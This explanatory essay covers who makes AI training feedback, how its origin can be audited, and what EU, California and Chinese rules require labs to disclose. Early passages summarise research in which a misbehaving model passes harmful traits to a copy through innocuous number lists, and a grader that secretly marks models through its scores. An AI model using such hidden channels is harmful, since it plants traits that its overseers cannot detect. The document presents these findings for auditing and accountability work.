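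More worrying traits passed between models in the same way. A model that had learned to behave badly in general produced lists of numbers, and another copy trained on those lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared when the two models shared a starting point and mostly vanished when they came from different families. The researchers explain that the two copies begin with identical parameters, so a small adjustment that makes one imitate the other's output, on any subject, also makes the rest of its behaviour more like the other's. A person reading the lists sees only numbers, because the signal isn't in what the numbers mean.

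This limits what we can conclude from the successful audit, since three teams searching number lists for suspicious documents would have found none. But it matters less for data that people write. A physician shares no parameters with the model, so her views on risk can't pass into it through a list of numbers. They have to appear in what she writes or chooses, though perhaps only as a slight tendency.

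The exception is a contractor who secretly uses a chatbot. If she pastes in answers from the lab's own assistant, and the lab trains a model that shares the assistant's starting point on them, the model could pick up traits that neither she nor the lab's checkers can see in the answers. If she uses a competitor's chatbot, these hidden traits probably won't transfer, although the model can still copy the chatbot's visible habits. The lab couldn't tell which had happened by reading the answers more carefully. It would have to know which model wrote them, and the contractor has a strong incentive not to say.

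### Testing a model from the outside

People outside a lab can sometimes show that a model was trained on particular data. The traditional method is a membership test, which checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a particular text than to similar text it wasn't trained on.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show how a membership test can identify the wrong dataset. They imagine an online clinic whose conversations between patients and physicians have leaked. A developer trains a model on a paraphrase of them and claims to have used only synthetic conversations from ChatGPT. Lower scores on the test should indicate training data, but the clinic's conversations scored 0.411 and the synthetic ones scored 0.115. Synthetic text is simpler and more predictable, so it gets a lower score even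 when the model wasn't trained on it.

Their alternative looks for patterns across a whole dataset instead of individual records. It has the model produce questions and answers with as little prompting as possible, so that they reflect its training. It then measures how closely these resemble the clinic's data in meaning and wording, and tests whether the resemblance could be a coincidence. Words typical of the clinic, such as "query" and "consult", persisted after the developer paraphrased the data, and even when one model learned from the data and then taught another. On medical and legal data, the method was consistently more reliable than earlier tests.

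Running this test requires a copy of the data, which most contractors don't have because they hand over their work and the rights to it. The experiments also used models fine-tuned on one particular dataset. A commercial chatbot learns from a great many datasets, so one clinic's vocabulary would be much harder to pick out.

The method would not help much with stolen rubrics either. If a rival had obtained some in the Mercor breach and trained on them, its model would have been exposed only to the scores they produced, never to their text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) addresses this case. It uses a grader that secretly favours certain harmless habits, such as one style of quotation mark in code or one of two valid ways to solve a counting problem. The grader adds 5% of the maximum score to a good answer that has the favoured habit and subtracts the same amount from a good answer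 that has the alternative.

Models trained on these scores picked up the habits. When the grader favoured one habit at a time, the share of correct answers that showed it was 6 to 65 percentage points higher than in models trained on normal scores. Accuracy hardly changed. The training method rescales scores within each batch of answers, which probably helps explain why such a small bonus had such a large effect. If all the answers in a batch are equally good, their scores differ only because of the secret bonus.

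The researchers then identified all eight marked models from their answers alone, and wrongly flagged none of 40 unmarked models. With so few models, the true error rates could be noticeably higher. A test that wrongly flags 7% of unmarked models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 40.

A vendor could use this to catch a client that shares its grader with someone else. It could also mark a lab's model without telling the lab, which would struggle to find the mark for the same reasons that a 52% preference is hard to find. The experiment is good evidence that a grader's preferences can enter a model through scores alone, at least when the grader is an AI that applies them consistently.

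The test works only because the researchers recorded the favoured habits before training began. There is no such record of physicians' attitudes to risk, but a lab could create one. It could ask each physician to judge a few hundred difficult cases before she starts work, then check whether training on her rubrics moves the model's answers to similar cases closer to hers, a check that no outsider could run.

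## What records of the data's origin exist, and who can demand them?

To compare its model's caution with each physician's, a lab has to know which physician made each judgement. That information belongs in a provenance record, which documents who made a piece of data, when, under which guidelines, and what anyone changed afterwards. Labs and vendors probably keep parts of such a record, but outsiders have almost no right to see them.

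### What one record would hold

Suppose three physicians compare two replies to the dizzy father's family. At first only one prefers "phone the prescriber today", and the other two prefer "mention it at the next appointment". A reviewer thinks waiting is unsafe and sends one of those two ratings back. That physician changes her choice, so "phone today" now wins by two votes to one. The lab's training file may contain only the question, the two replies and the winner. A full record would hold much more:

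| Field | Example | Question it answers | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater number | R-2207 | Do a few people supply most of the judgements? | Low alone, but it links all of one person's work |
| Relevant background | Geriatrician, 12 years in practice | Would other raters choose differently? | High, because details can identify her |
| Guideline version | Medical advice, version 14 | Did a new instruction change the ratings? | None |
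| Time taken | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Did haste affect the choice? | Moderate, because it requires monitoring |
| Votes before aggregation | 2–1 for waiting | How divided were the raters? | Moderate, because it exposes dissenters |
| Reviewer changes | V-31 returned one rating, and the rater changed it | Whose opinion does the label reflect? | Moderate, for the rater and the reviewer |
| AI assistance | None declared | Did a chatbot make the judgement? | Low if raters declare it, high if software watches their screens |

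Here the record would show that the reviewer decided the result. Without the original votes, the label looks like an ordinary majority.

The fields are most useful together. Suppose the share of cautious choices rises from 50% to 60% in a month when the vendor issues new guidelines and also hires 200 physicians. If the records include rater numbers and guideline versions, the lab can look separately at the physicians who worked under both versions. If their share also rose to 60%, the new guidelines are the likely cause. If it stayed at 50%, the new physicians probably caused the rise.

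Background is the hardest field to justify collecting. Sorting people by 40 medical specialties, five age bands, two sexes, 50 states and eight religious categories gives 160,000 combinations. That is more than five times the number of contractors Mercor has working in a given week, so many of them would be the only person with their combination and could be identified without a name. Such records can also be stolen, as Mercor's user database was. Under EU data-protection law, companies also need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process information about someone's religion, politics or health.

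Raters may also fear that a vendor will use their answers to select them, as one xAI worker believed the company did with left-leaning tutors. A vendor could reduce both risks by having an outside body run a voluntary survey after hiring and release results only for groups above a minimum size, such as 50. But some raters would decline to answer, and the results would leave out the smallest groups. The guideline version has neither problem, takes almost no effort to record and identifies nobody, so labs have little excuse for not keeping it.

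### What the labs disclose

Labs publish a system card or technical report with most major models, but these mainly cover capabilities and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 listed data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data. Anthropic wrote that workers on outside platforms choose between replies, test safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, and that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 mentioned information from "human trainers" in a single sentence about training data. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed human preference data as part of post-training.

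None of the three disclosed the vendors behind this data, the number of raters, the raters' countries or the guidelines they followed. Anthropic's statement is the fullest, but it describes how the company wants vendors to treat workers and doesn't identify who decided how cautious Claude should be.

The most systematic comparison of such disclosures is an annual index run mainly from American universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information. Three of these concern paid human data:

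- the five largest sources of new human-made data
- the instructions for making it
- the workers' pay, location and labour protections

The three items on human data belong to a group of 12 about acquiring data. OpenAI met one of the 12, so it disclosed at most one of the three on human data. Anthropic met three of the 12, Google and Meta four each, xAI none, and IBM all 12. The scores apply to models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

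The scoring is fairly generous. A company that is forbidden by contract to disclose something can usually earn the point by explaining that clearly. In the 2024 edition, several companies gained points by stating that they used no human labour. A high score therefore doesn't always mean a company has published its guidelines. A company could even get a perfect score without disclosing most of the record above, since none of the three items covers raters' professional or social background, their disagreements or reviewers' changes.

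Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic was one of the companies that stopped submitting, so the researchers compiled its initial report from public documents.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more about how they built their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand this information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. A hospital group negotiating a large contract may therefore have a better chance of learning who rated a model's medical answers than a patient who uses the free version.

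### A fuller account, for a test

Meta disclosed much more about paid participants in a benchmark than labs usually do about the people behind their training data. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes 820 reasoning problems that Meta wrote to test AI models. For comparison, Meta had people answer the problems with AI help. The data vendor Labelbox recruited 246 participants in three categories: science and engineering undergraduates, people with or studying for PhDs in those fields, and undergraduates in other subjects. Meta's team approved every participant's profile before work began. Two people from each category answered each problem.

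The paper reproduces the participants' instructions. Each person had five hours for 20 problems and could use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and other tools. They could paste in a chatbot's answer but were supposed to do so only as a last resort. They had to list the kinds of resources they used, but did so only once for the whole batch, so nobody can tell which answers came from a chatbot.

Patel and colleagues also report that they excluded 51 participants, about a fifth of the total, for misunderstanding the task or submitting almost nothing.

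The paper doesn't give the participants' pay, countries or ages. It also gives less detail about the people who decided the right answers than about those who took the test. Mathematicians, software engineers and specialists in law, medicine and finance wrote the problems and rubrics, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or how Meta selected them. It does include the rules these experts followed, such as making each criterion test only one fact. They needed about 11 hours per problem, including review.

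Meta could reveal this much partly because a benchmark is only credible if other researchers know how it works. Publishing the guidelines for training data, by contrast, would help competitors. Still, GIM shows that a lab can approve individual workers and publish the instructions they receive even when a vendor is involved.

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the type and origin of their training data, how they obtained and selected it, and how they looked for biases. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can demand this documentation, but the public can't. Fines became possible in August 2026.

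OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, but Meta has not. The code's documentation form covers the methods and resources a developer used to annotate data, which includes contractors' work. But a lab could probably satisfy that item by writing that paid experts compared replies under written guidelines, without attaching the guidelines or describing the experts. The Act's own list for general-purpose models doesn't explicitly include labelling procedures, unlike its list for high-risk AI systems, whose duties don't apply yet.

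The second duty is to publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office's template covers post-training as well as pretraining and sorts data by source, such as public datasets, crawled websites, users and synthetic data. The office designed it largely to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. It has no fields for raters' backgrounds, their instructions or how often they disagreed. The code encourages companies to consider publishing more of their technical documentation, but they don't have to.

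### California

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online, where anyone can read it, since January 2026. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers data that contractors produce for fine-tuning. Developers must state the number and types of data points, whether they bought or licensed the data, how they cleaned or modified it, and when it was collected. For labelled data, they must also state the types of labels.

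"Human preferences between two replies" would probably be a sufficient description of the physicians' comparison. The law also requires labs to name the "sources or owners" of datasets. Contractors usually sign over the rights to their work, so a lab that owns the data could arguably name itself and leave out the vendor. The law doesn't give regulators or the public a right to inspect the records behind the summary.

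### China

China's rules come much closer to requiring a provenance record. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) took effect in November 2025 and applies directly to whoever organises the labelling, which would often be a data vendor. That organisation must write rules that set out the goals, methods and quality measures, with separate rules for teaching abilities and for teaching safety. It must also train and test its labellers and record who received which tasks.

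When several labellers disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and the organisation records it. For each correction, the organisation must log the original and corrected labels, who made each one, and when. If the vendor treated the returned rating in the physicians' case as a correction, the changed vote would appear in this log.

The standard doesn't explicitly require organisers to keep every vote, and an arbitrator's ruling replaces the disagreement with a single label. It contains nothing on labellers' age, politics, religion or other personal background. Clients can use the standard to check a delivery, and independent assessors can use it to review the rules and logs, but it gives the public no access.

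These records also serve a political purpose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated an earlier draft as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A log that lets a researcher trace a label to a labeller would also help officials find a labeller who allowed such criticism.

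The final text is less demanding than the draft in at least one respect. The draft recommended that safety examples make up at least 30% of the labelled data for fine-tuning, while the final version recommends 3% of all labelled data.

It is unclear how strictly anyone enforces the standard. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45674, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. However, a companion standard supports the registration and testing of public AI services, and according to CSET's translation of it, the two can be used together. Regulators could therefore give the labelling rules more force in practice. But CSET doubts that the companion's stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

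### What each rule reaches

| | EU technical documentation | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 | China's labelling standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Through the data's origin, though perhaps not by name | In general terms | Perhaps, as "sources or owners" | Yes, directly |
| Guidelines | Annotation methods, under the voluntary code | No | No | Yes, in writing |
| Rater demographics | Not specifically | No | No | No |
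| Disagreement | Not specifically | No | No | Arbitration and correction records |
| Who may see the record | AI Office and national authorities | Anyone | Anyone | Clients and assessors |

Publicly available records contain the least information about how raters made their judgements. Protecting labs' trade secrets and raters' privacy are defensible reasons for this, but neither justifies withholding the guidelines and the rate of disagreement from a regulator, since these need not identify anyone.

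Contractors may be able to request some records themselves, because EU data-protection law lets people request the personal data that a company holds about them. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments count as personal data. By the same reasoning, a physician working as a contractor in Dublin could probably request her own ratings and her reviewer's comments on them, but she would have no general right to her colleagues' ratings.

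### When disclosure becomes marketing

Requiring vendors to fill in a form doesn't guarantee useful answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and government agencies. The agencies wanted evidence for judging risks, while vendors often treated the form as an advertisement or a harmless formality. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checked whether vendors had answered every question, and left individual agencies to judge the answers.

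Legal risk, competition, and uncertainty about how readers would interpret details discouraged vendors from giving them. A data vendor has the same incentives. If a lab asks who its raters are, "a diverse network of highly qualified experts" would fully answer the question but reveal almost nothing. A better question would be what share of ratings the vendor discarded, and how those ratings differed from the ones it kept.

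Labs are in a stronger position than most local governments because they can test the data and require access to records by contract. Members of the public who read a lab's own account of its data can do neither. Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in such forms as a way to start a conversation, as long as testing or outside evaluation follows.

### What a cryptographic proof can and can't show

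Cryptography can expose some false claims about training data. A program converts each record into a short code, called a hash, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. The lab publishes that final hash before training. If it later changes even one record, the recomputed hash won't match the published one. With a million records, the lab can prove that a particular record is in the dataset by supplying about 20 intermediate hashes, without revealing the other records.

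*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines this technique with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. The system is designed to prove that a model was produced by running a declared training procedure on the committed data. It can also enforce quotas, so a lab could prove that no more than a fifth of its training examples came from one vendor. The method covers fine-tuning that starts from a public model and adjusts a small set of parameters. A leading lab that trains a secret model from scratch would need a much more extensive method.

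Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only which labels the lab used. In the three physicians' case, the committed record might list "phone today" as the winning label. The proof would be equally valid if all three had agreed from the start, if the reviewer had pressed one of them to change her vote, or if a chatbot had made the choice.

A vendor could make its records more accurate by committing to each vote as soon as a physician submits it. The physician would keep a receipt, and the vendor would have to record any later change as a new entry. The vendor could then also prove that it had counted the votes by the declared rule. This would expose secret edits, but it would not reveal that a physician had chosen the cautious reply only because she expected the reviewer to reject the other one. An auditor would have to ask her, and her confidentiality agreement might forbid her to answer.
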